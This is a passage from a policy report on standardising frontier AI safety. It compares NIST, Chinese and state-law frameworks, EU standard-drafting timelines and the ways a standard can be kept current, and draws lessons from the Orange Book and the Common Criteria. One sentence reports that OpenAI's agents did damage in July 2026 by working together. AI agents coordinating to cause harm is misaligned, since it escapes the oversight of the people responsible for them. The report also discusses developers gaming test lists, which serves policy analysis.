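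NIST's later guidance is much narrower. In January 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the results. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the listed practices were already established, so the draft does not yet record a consensus. Comments closed on 31 March, and evaluators were still citing the first draft in July.

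Two companion reports are further from being rules. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, which offers statistical methods for analysing benchmark scores. According to NIST, AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring models after release. The move from misuse in general to benchmarks may reflect the change of government in January 2025 as much as the state of the science.

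The institute behind the drafts has also become less stable. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That makes it hard for other countries' committees to build on its test results. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

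The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, told agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results meet the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers are to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before trusted partners receive it. The White House completed the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

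Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts the secret benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Publishing the test could tell attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to do well on it, but keeping it secret means that nobody outside can compare the American threshold with a company's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the threshold with no outside check, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Experts with security clearance could then find mistakes without the test being published.

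### An international guide to the easier tests

Ten governments, including the EU, the UK and the US, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that test advanced AI. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators. Because the EU is a member, this is probably the easiest of these documents for a European committee to use.

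Under the guide, evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a test, check that leading models do not already score near the maximum, and compare automatic marking with human marking on a sample of answers. They should also record every change to the prompts and its effect on the score.

It also says that evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way but need not give every model the same prompt. A model may do badly only because the prompt does not suit it, so a standard that required identical prompts would make results look comparable while understating what some models can do.

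The guide leaves out nearly all the difficulties described in earlier sections. It does not cover agents, safeguards, uplift studies, a model's tendencies or the interpretation of results. It covers elicitation, but gives no general rule for when testers have done enough, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Ten governments could therefore agree on how to run a question-and-answer test properly, which is useful, but not on what the score means for public safety.

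Some of the same governments have promised to go further. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, nine heads of state or government and nine companies committed on 9 November to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", supported by common technical standards. This implies that they did not think they already had such a framework. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China are not among the signatories.

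### Developers, China and the international standards bodies

The Frontier Model Forum published a series of general technical reports in 2025 on thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment. The reports usefully describe what members do, but a member could follow them and still choose its own thresholds, and the Forum does not enforce them. In a separate brief on biological tests, intended to build "a preliminary consensus", the Forum calls the science of safety evaluations "nascent", the word the UK government had used in 2023.

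Both government and research bodies in China have issued guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers AI in general, including weapons misuse and loss of control, and gives principles and countermeasures rather than test methods.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, is closer to Western companies' policies. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not go ahead. The laboratory tested recent models from several developers and found that none had crossed a red line. Few organisations have applied a single set of lines to several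 developers' models, though the laboratory chose these lines itself.

ISO and IEC do not seem to have published a risk standard specifically for frontier models, though ANSI's planned framework may eventually become the basis for one.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 turned some of this voluntary practice into law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not name a standard, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, a NIST draft or the Forum's reports and still face questions about whether it had chosen well.

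The law's supporters see this openness as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in a framework as a choice California still has to make. Like the Commission with its Code, the state is collecting experience before it fixes the rules.

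Laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If no standard exists by then, auditors may end up checking whether each company followed its own framework.

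### Where the documents agree

| Document | Risks covered | Thresholds | Test methods | Criteria for safeguards | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK list, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, harm to society | Testable, but chosen by the company | General advice | Company decides in advance | Encouraged |
| NIST AI 800-1, draft | Deliberate misuse | Chosen by the developer | Appendix on existing methods | General practices, no minimum | Encouraged |
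| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and the network's guide | None in particular | None | Detailed, for automated tests | None | Guide written for outside evaluators |
| US executive order, 2026 | Cyber | Classified | Classified | None public | None |
| Forum's general reports | Weapons, cyber, autonomous AI | Each member's own | Survey of members' methods | Survey of types, no minimum | Described, left to the member |
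| Shanghai framework | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, harm to society | Red and yellow lines | Tests for particular risks | Stricter in each zone | Encouraged |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | Developer must publish its own | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own | Developer describes it; audits only in Illinois |

The documents that deal with risk management have much in common. Nearly all list weapons and cyberattacks as risks, and most list loss of control. They call for developers to test a model before release, add safeguards as it becomes more dangerous, and record what they did. A European committee could draft clauses on these points with little risk of contradicting anyone.

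The documents differ on thresholds. The UK list and the California law leave them to developers, the Shanghai framework sets its own, and the American government keeps its threshold secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in the US in November, argues that AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. It proposes that federal agencies write a common scale, with safeguards for each level, within six months. Agencies could probably publish a scale that quickly, but they would have to decide how much risk each level represents, which companies and researchers have not done in three years.

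The documents agree less on elicitation than their shared vocabulary suggests. The Code bases the level of effort on what a criminal in the relevant scenario could do, while the network's guide bases it on the purpose of the test. NIST's draft uses a different term, "performance optimisation", for the same activity. On acceptable risk, the UK list offers "as low as reasonably practicable" as one possible criterion, and California requires developers to explain their decisions but does not specify which decisions would be wrong.

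### How independent the agreement is

Counting documents exaggerates the agreement, because several of them draw on one another. California's law inspired the other two state laws, so the three are closer to one opinion than to three. The network's guide builds on NIST's benchmark draft, and the US belongs to the network. The UK list took six of its nine processes from promises that leading companies had made in July 2023, so the later match between companies' frameworks and the list partly reflects what companies had already promised.

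Some of the same people also worked on several of these documents. Ziosi led the Oxford comparison of safety frameworks, co-wrote the proposal to divide work between standards bodies and faster organisations, and helped write the Carnegie report. Her co-author Sophie Williams works at GovAI and had commented with Schuett and other colleagues on NIST's first misuse draft, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Two other co-authors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and Tino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

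Outside organisations have also tried to shape the drafts. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" in its second misuse draft, but this is the group's own account, and submitting a comment does not prove influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives NIST comments that draw on reports by a working group of 20 people, some from leading AI companies.

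Using the same advisers is reasonable, because few people know the subject well and a government that ignored them would write worse guidance. But when one adviser helps with two documents, the second adds little evidence that someone outside the field would reach the same view, even if the conclusion is right. Agreement between Chinese and Western documents should count for more, because they come from separate political systems. Even so, the Shanghai framework draws on ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, two of the general standards in the Oxford comparison.

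The disagreements are more informative, because people who read each other's drafts, move between the same organisations and mostly want the same outcome have still not agreed on a threshold for any of the main risks, or on how much elicitation is enough. A European committee would probably find those questions harder, since it would also include trade unions, consumer groups and companies that had no part in these documents. The enquiry stage would show whether a wider readership accepts the parts that are already agreed. EN 18286 failed its first vote even though it covered mostly familiar procedures.

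## Model releases against the time it takes to write a standard

A committee would need years to write a harmonised standard, even if it kept to the points on which these documents agree, and developers release new frontier models every few months. How much this matters depends on which clauses would be out of date by the time the Commission cited the standard.

### How long each stage takes

The table compares the 2024 averages in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* with the record of EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard for the AI Act.

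| Stage | Average in 2024 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | Adopted in May 2023 |
| Drafting, enquiry and vote | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if the text builds on an international standard | 3.1 years, to July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | 1.2 years | 3 months, to October 2026 |

The averages add up to about six years. The Commission told member states in June 2025 that this was "much too slow", according to the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025). Starting from an international text has made drafting slower on average, and a European committee might do this with the American framework that ANSI is planning.

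ISO gives its committees 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, counted from the day its members approve the project. New projects that ISO (2026) listed in June had 24 or 36 months, even on settled subjects such as bar codes and lignin. Committees can also extend their deadlines. In ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024), a committee revising a directory of terms for trade documents changed its development period to 36 months because its project leader thought 24 were too few.

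### The record of the AI Act's standards

In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (request M/593). The deadline was April 2025, 23 months later. In 2024, European committees took an average of 2.6 years to draft a standard with no legal role, so the deadline would have been tight even for a familiar subject.

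In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with M/613, which kept the ten subjects and moved the deadline to 31 August, ten weeks away. The committee also missed the new deadline.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the wider working groups would give final comments before the enquiry. If a draft passed its enquiry, the committee would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The new target was the end of 2026.

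The quality management draft went to enquiry soon afterwards and failed. JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for disputed comments, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised text in July.

CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July, but the European Parliament dates the standard to October, when the Official Journal cited it. Publication came about 38 months after the request, and the presumption of conformity began with the citation, after about 41 months.

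The other requested standards were still in development in October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management standard among them. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may soon have to extend it or issue a third request.

The 2026 amendment postponed the law's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Frontier developers, whose duties have applied since August 2025, got no such postponement.

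### Why it took so long

EN 18286 took about the average time for a European standard to draft, and much less than the average time to assess. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figures may count drafting from a later date than the request. The other nine subjects have already taken longer than average.

The Commission first requested standards more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the experts were drafting from a proposal that legislators were still changing. Standards for frontier models would not have this problem, since Article 55 is already law.

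The subject was also new. In its 2025 request, the European Commission called the matters "technically complex and novel", and Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, notes that the request covered areas with no existing state of the art. But novelty can't be the whole explanation. Smith also mentions that the revision of a European cement standard has gone on for more than ten years.

Consensus takes time in a large group. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the biggest and most diverse European committees in memory, and it had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025. Most standards experts do this work alongside their ordinary jobs. The European Commission says its fellowship programme for digital standards has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts, or roughly €8,000 each, which would not pay for years of drafting.

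CEN and CENELEC mostly blame delays on the extra checks that a harmonised standard needs. By their figures, these checks add about half a year to the drafting of a European text, and citation adds more than a year. The checks have a legal purpose, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that the final text complies with the law. Without any Commission involvement, drafting would still take 2.6 years.

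The European Commission did some of its checking earlier for the AI Act. It told the Ombudsman, who was looking into how open the process is, that about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft in February 2025. This early review may explain why the Commission could cite EN 18286 within three months of the standard's adoption.

### A request in January 2027

Suppose the Commission requested a frontier standard in January 2027. Past experience gives quite different completion dates, depending on which case the new standard resembles:

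| If the work went as fast as | Published | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act | October 2028 | Early 2029, if the Commission took three months |
| EN 18286 | March 2030 | June 2030 |
| The 2024 average for European texts | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |
| The 2024 average for texts built on international standards | Mid-2031 | Summer 2032 |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of connected products and software. The Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, and the first came out 21 months later, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. All four rows assume that the Commission could issue a request next month, but preparing one takes 1.7 years on average, and the Commission has not announced that it has started.

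The third row is the best guide to an ordinary project, but EN 18286 is the closest in subject, so mid-2030 is a reasonable central estimate. By then developers will have replaced today's models many times. Anthropic's main releases show the pace:

- **2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November.
- **2026:** Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April (for vetted partners only), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September, and version 5.2 of both in November.

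The five releases of 2026 came about ten weeks apart on average. At that rate, one company would release about 18 more models in 41 months, though many would be modest updates. The step from Claude 4 to Fable 5 took 13 months, so if only a new whole number counts as a generation, about three generations would pass in 41 months.

Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so measured ability is a better guide to how much models change while a committee writes a standard. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean nearly nine doublings in 41 months. If models can do an hour of an expert's work now, they would be able to do about ten weeks of it by then. The trend can't be relied on to last until 2030, but even at half that speed, the tasks would become about 20 times longer.

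The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score was falling about 13-fold a year. That fall would affect any clause that fixed how much computing testers must use. If the same trend held for hacking, an attempt at a cyber range that cost $85 in early 2026 would cost about $7 a year later, and an attacker with the same money could make 13 attempts instead of one.

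A test can become obsolete during the final stage of writing a standard. JTC 21 took more than five months to get EN 18286 from the close of comments to adoption, and Anthropic's Firefox test went from new to nearly useless in about five months. If a committee had put that test in its draft, the experts commenting on it might have found nothing wrong, but the test would have stopped distinguishing between leading models before anyone could follow the standard.

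### Could a frontier standard go faster?

The Code took eleven months, so experts can write rules for frontier models within a year. But its drafters did not need the approval of national standards bodies. Under an older CEN timetable, a committee had 8 months to prepare its draft for the enquiry and another 15.5 to reach the final vote, so copying the Code word for word would save 8 months at most. CEN-CENELEC is now phasing in the changes in *Improving the EN Development Process*, which should save some more time by shortening votes and often dropping the last one.

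A frontier standard would also be narrower than the high-risk ones, which have to work for recruitment software, medical devices and police systems, and deal with fundamental rights in each. Article 55 places four duties on perhaps 5 to 15 companies. That should reduce disputes, though EN 18286 was fairly narrow too, and it failed its first vote. The experts would also have to cover subjects such as loss of control, where there is less existing practice than in quality management.

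EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work, and the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act contains general principles for managing security. Detailed standards for particular kinds of product are still to come. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a frontier standard on organisation and record-keeping could arrive well before one on tests.

Such a standard would also age more slowly. The UK government's list of processes from October 2023 is more than three years old, about the time EN 18286 took to draft. The list's advice to test models before release, protect them from theft and set thresholds in advance still applies. Clauses that name a responsible executive, set deadlines for reporting incidents or require testers to report how much results vary between runs should also last.

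### What speed does and doesn't decide

These figures are a strong reason to keep specific tasks, token budgets and pass marks out of the body of a harmonised standard. Even the fastest case in the table took 21 months, several times longer than some cyber tests have remained useful.

Writing standards faster also has risks. Under the measures of October 2025, a draft could become a standard with its critics' comments still unanswered. This would probably do little harm in a quality management standard, but in a model testing standard, one of those comments might be that a test no longer detects the danger it was meant to detect. Developers could then rely on that test, with the presumption of conformity, until the next version came out.

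Because standards are slow to draft, the Commission has to request clauses on organisation, reporting and security soon if it wants them in force in 2030. It loses little if models change in the meantime.

Deciding how much risk society should accept would be just as hard if CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard in a month.

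## Ways to keep a standard up to date

Standards bodies have several ways to update their standards or publish something more quickly. Most of these save time by requiring fewer people to agree, but in EU law a text agreed by fewer people usually carries less legal weight.

### Amending the text

ISO and the European bodies review each standard at least every five years, and the committee decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. That can be often enough for a process standard. ISO published the current edition of ISO 14971, on medical devices, in 2019, twelve years after the previous one.

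A committee can also amend part of a standard between reviews. But an amendment to a European standard normally needs its own enquiry and approval, and the Commission has to assess and cite an amendment to a harmonised standard. Amending therefore saves time mainly in drafting, because the experts only have to agree on the parts that change. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked the EU to make harmonised standards simpler to revise.

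### Documents that need less agreement

A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing. At ISO, two-thirds of the members voting in the responsible committee can approve one without a wider vote of national bodies. A publicly available specification, or PAS, needs only a simple majority of the committee and expires after six years at most. A committee can approve a PAS at the stage where the writers of a full standard have only a working draft (ISO, 2012). CEN and CENELEC also issue technical specifications, and a committee could use one to describe how to run a cyber test. But the Commission can cite only full European standards as harmonised standards, so a developer that followed the specification would get no presumption of conformity.

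ISO and IEC also use the name PAS for a process in which an approved outside organisation submits its finished specification for adoption by vote. Fast-track adoption similarly sends an existing standard straight to the national bodies, with no drafting stages.

Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, shows how fast-track adoption can go wrong. The industry association Ecma submitted the text, which was about 6,000 pages long, in December 2006. In Sweden, a number of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee just before its vote. The Swedish body then annulled the vote because one member had voted twice. The international vote failed in September 2007, and the national bodies submitted thousands of comments. They approved a revised text in 2008, four countries appealed without success, and ISO published the standard that November. The fast track had taken 23 months,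 about as long as an ordinary project, and many people no longer trusted the result. Most fast-track texts cause far less trouble, but in frontier AI, as in this case, a few companies have a great deal at stake and hardly anyone else can check the text quickly.

CEN and CENELEC also publish workshop agreements, which are quicker to produce than standards. According to CEN, anyone can propose one by finding a national standards body to run the workshop. Existing committees in the field get 30 days to object, and CEN announces the opening meeting at least 30 days ahead. Only registered participants have to agree on the final text, and public comment is optional. The agreement lasts three years and can be renewed once.

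Workshop agreements seem well suited to AI testing. CEN-CENELEC's *Workshop Agreements (CWA)* says that a European standard may not be the best choice for technology that is not yet stable. However, workshops are not allowed to deal with safety. According to KAN's *Revised CEN CENELEC guide on workshop agreements*, they are not allowed to cover matters governed by EU legal acts either. KAN, a German body that monitors workplace safety standards, campaigned for the safety ban for years. Both rules exclude a workshop on Article 55. The Commission was less strict in 2003, when it gave three agreements on the security of electronic signatures a presumption of conformity, according to MDWiki's *CEN Workshop Agreement*.

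NIST's "zero drafts" speed up the start of the process. The agency writes a rough text, collects comments from anyone interested and hands the result to a standards body, which runs its normal procedure. A European committee that started from such a draft would save part of the eight months that CEN's older timetable allows for preparing one. It would still need the enquiry, the approval and the citation, and the draft would reflect NIST's choices about what to cover.

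### Standards that change all the time

WHATWG, a group run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, maintains the standard for HTML, the web's main language, as a single online text that it edits continually. An editor normally accepts a change once at least two browser makers support it and somebody has written tests for it. Mistakes show up quickly, because a browser that follows a bad rule displays web pages wrongly and its users complain. A bad rule for testing biological risk would produce no such complaints. WHATWG also publishes a frozen copy about every six months, because its members' patent promises must refer to a fixed text.

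The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, updates a published document by replacing it with a new one, never by editing it. Anyone can take part, and a working group needs only "rough consensus", so a few objectors cannot block a text. The process can still be slow. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, took more than four years and 28 drafts.

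TLS stays current between versions because its list of encryption methods is separate from the standard itself. Anyone who has published a stable description of a method can have it added to the list, but the Task Force must formally approve marking a method as "recommended". A list of AI tests could work the same way, with easy entry for new tests and a stricter procedure for deciding which ones a developer should rely on.

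Security practice uses such lists widely. The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, and a company's duty to repair known flaws grows as entries are added. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and in 2021 it ordered federal agencies to repair them by the dates on the list. Because CISA controls both the order and the list, each new entry comes from a body with the authority to require the repair. In April 2025, the US government's contract with the non-profit MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, came within about a day of lapsing. A standard that depends on an outside list needs a plan in case the list is no longer maintained.

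### Why EU law fixes the version

The Commission cites a particular edition of a harmonised standard. In May 2022, for example, it cited the 2019 edition of the European version of ISO 14971, with its 2021 amendment, for medical devices. If the standards bodies publish a new edition, the presumption of conformity still applies to the old one until the Commission cites the new one.

References inside a standard raise the same problem. A dated reference, such as "ISO 14971:2019", means that edition only, while an undated one means whatever edition is current. If a harmonised standard required developers to use the latest version of an institute's virology test, the institute could change what earns the presumption of conformity at any time. Drafters of harmonised standards therefore normally use dated references.

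The European Court of Justice made the objection stronger in *James Elliott* (2016), a case about stone that swelled and cracked a building in Dublin. The court ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, although a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, from requesting a standard to citing it. If an outside institute could rewrite a cited test by itself, it would be changing part of EU law without that control.

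In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused on copyright grounds. The Court ruled for the non-profits because people must be able to find out what the law requires. When a standard changes over time, anyone should at least be able to see which version applied on a given day, and dated copies like WHATWG's would make that possible. But if the cited standard included test questions, the public would have a strong claim to see those too, including attackers and developers who wanted to train their models to pass. The questions therefore have to stay outside the cited text.

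The law may become more flexible. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the 2012 one. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technology among the reasons. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a full standard is being written. The Commission could also make more use of specifications from outside bodies, under conditions. It expects the average time for a standard to fall from six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. It is also unclear whether a list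 of tests for frontier models would qualify.

### A fixed core and a six-monthly annex

Suppose a committee writes a process standard meant to last ten years and adds an annex of recommended tests, which a small expert group revises every March and September. For cyber risk, the annex might list three sets of tasks with a minimum token budget for each, and the group might drop a set once a leading model solves 90 percent of it.

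The Commission has to cite every version of the annex if it is to carry the presumption of conformity. Suppose the experts need two months to choose tests, one for comments and one to decide. If the Commission then took three months to assess the annex, as it did for EN 18286, which was fast, the new version would take effect seven months after work on it began. That is tolerable if the Commission keeps a team permanently at work. If the assessment took 1.2 years, the 2024 average, the experts would have published two newer versions before the Commission cited the first. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the Commission to set up a permanent assessment team with experts from several disciplines. That would help reduce the delay, though ANEC's reason is to keep harmonised standards in line with EU law and fundamental rights.

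The alternative is to leave the annex outside the presumption. The core could contain a clause like this:

> The developer shall use tests that still distinguish between the most capable models, and shall show that they do. It shall consider every test on the current list and give written reasons for leaving any out.

The clause's first sentence sets a real requirement. This matters because the Commission's 2025 standardisation request for high-risk systems does not accept a clause that only points to another document. The list of tests can change without the Commission's approval because running those tests does not by itself earn the presumption of conformity. The AI Office could maintain the list with advice from the Scientific Panel. This version is probably workable under present law, though no court has considered one like it, and it would leave developers less certain about whether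 they comply.

**What happens to models already on sale?** A model might do well on the tests in the March list but fail a new test in the September list. If the old result counts forever, the developer can rely on evidence known to be out of date. If it lapses immediately, the developer has no valid result for a model it tested properly. The EU usually handles this with a transition period. RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* describes one for medical devices. Five years is reasonable for changing labels, but Anthropic, at its 2026 pace, would release about 26 models in that time. The Code already sets a better schedule for frontier developers, who must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Each update could use the list then in force.

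A company could game the system by releasing a model in the last week of August to avoid the September list. The six-monthly update would limit the gain to a few months, but by then it may be impossible to recall a model that anyone can download. A company could also train its models on the listed tasks, so an independent tester would need to keep some tasks secret. The rule for dropping obsolete tests also fails if the strongest model is one that its developer uses only internally, because outsiders don't know that it has passed 90 percent and the test stays on the list. Giving each test an expiry date would be safer, because a test would then drop off the list unless the experts renewed it, and everyone could see the gap if they fell behind.

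Most of the danger lies in choosing the tests. A company could propose a test that makes its own models look harmless, and the experts might accept it in good faith because nobody had offered another. With only two months to choose, they would have little time to build their own.

### Who can keep up with a faster process

One person told Roberts and Ziosi in an interview that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. An annex updated every six months would go through three revisions in that time. A slow process gives civil society experts time to read the draft, consult their members and object, and each faster route in this section shortens or removes that time.

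Wider participation can also slow agreement. Interviewees said that people who attend irregularly reopen points on which the others have nearly agreed. The Commission's proposal would tighten deadlines and strengthen duties to involve small firms, academics and civil society, but these aims conflict. ANEC warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) asks for stronger representation of small firms.

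Splitting the standard into a core and an annex eases this conflict somewhat. Civil society groups could spend their limited hours on the core, which sets out when a company must withhold a model and who reviews that decision. They would lose some influence over the tests in the annex, which matters because the choice of tests can determine in practice whether a company ever reaches its own limit. The expert group could at least publish who proposed each test and which models the proposer sells.

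Revising the Code avoids most of the legal difficulty, since a new text needs no votes by national bodies and no citation in the Official Journal. An outdated test would also do less harm in the Code, which gives no presumption of conformity. But officials in the AI Office would both steer the revision and judge whether companies had followed the rules, and trade unions or consumer groups that disliked a change could comment on it but not vote it down. A full revision would also be too slow for tests if it took eleven months, as the original did, and the Commission has no fixed date for starting one.

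The AI Office could publish a list of tests as guidance under the Code much sooner. If it did so in mid-2027 and revised the list every six months, it would have made about six revisions by mid-2030, when a frontier standard requested now might take effect. The committee could then see how long each revision had taken, which companies' tests it had included and whether anyone outside the companies had managed to take part.

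## What happened when automated driving and computer security were standardised early

Supporters of waiting and supporters of starting early both make predictions that can be checked against what happened in two other fields. In computer security, American officials published criteria for testing products in 1983, when researchers had built only a few prototypes of the most secure systems the criteria described. In automated driving, engineers tried to apply a 2011 standard for car electronics to software that learns from examples. The standard suited that software poorly, and committees have been writing companion documents ever since.

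### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing files they were not cleared to read. The Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA funded several experimental systems. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, then turned the ideas behind them into the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The Defense Department reissued it with revisions as a formal standard in 1985, according to Chokhani (1992).

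Government evaluators placed each product in one of seven classes. The lowest, D, was for products that earned no higher class. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, lists the evaluations in the other six:

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does and clears storage before reusing it | 32 |
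| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy, and users cannot override the labels | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | A more carefully structured design that evaluators can analyse | 11 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The centre expected companies to begin at C2 and move up as customers asked for more. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" and expected the interesting work to be at B2 and above. But commercial customers did not want secrecy labels, and in a Navy experiment, a system built on the underlying theory proved almost unusable for military email. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its product for the top security class in 1990 because too few people would buy it. By then the government had lowered its aim, and under a 1987 policy, agencies that handled national security information were to use C2 systems.

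The technology also changed. Schaefer, one of the book's contributors, recalls in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone computers. Within a few years, most of the security problems came from networks. A frontier AI standard written around tests of one agent at a time could become outdated in the same way, since OpenAI's agents did their damage in July 2026 by working together.

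Even experts who had helped with the Orange Book misread it. An early draft gave IBM's access-control product as an example of class C2, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in the lower class, C1. Evaluators and companies also disagreed about which "named objects" C2 systems had to protect. Files clearly counted, but channels between running programs were disputed. An online forum on such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. The book's writers had worked together for years and knew what they meant, but the evaluators had only the text, and the centre had removed the example systems before publication. A frontier AI standard that used a phrase like "significant uplift" would cause similar arguments, so its writers should keep worked examples in the final version.

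Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. Researchers and companies spent years on secrecy labels and documents that customers never used. He also credits it with making companies take security seriously and with starting a process that led to international cooperation, but he says it is an open question whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway. This is an insider's judgement, as he reviewed the original drafts.

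### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990. Under the Orange Book, a product with better security features also needed a more thorough examination. ITSEC separated features from checking, so a company could claim any security features and then choose one of six levels of checking. But a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic now had to pay for two evaluations.

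The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, replaced both systems in the late 1990s. They kept ITSEC's separation, along with its security targets and its levels of checking, and added protection profiles. In the Common Criteria, the three work like this:

- **Protection profile:** a list of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, which any maker can claim to meet.
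- **Security target:** one maker's statement of what its own product does. Evaluators check the product against this statement and nothing else.
- **Evaluation assurance level:** a number from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly the evaluators looked. At level 1 they mostly test the product's functions. At level 4 they also study its design and some of its source code, and level 7 requires a mathematical check of the design.

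Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience in an American testing laboratory to describe an evaluation. The maker of a router, for example, writes the security target and hires an accredited laboratory. The evaluators follow the maker's manual to put the router into the exact configuration the claim covers. They try things it should refuse, such as a forged security certificate, and check that it refuses them for the right reason. They also search public records for known flaws and try to exploit them. A government body reviews the work and issues the certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise.

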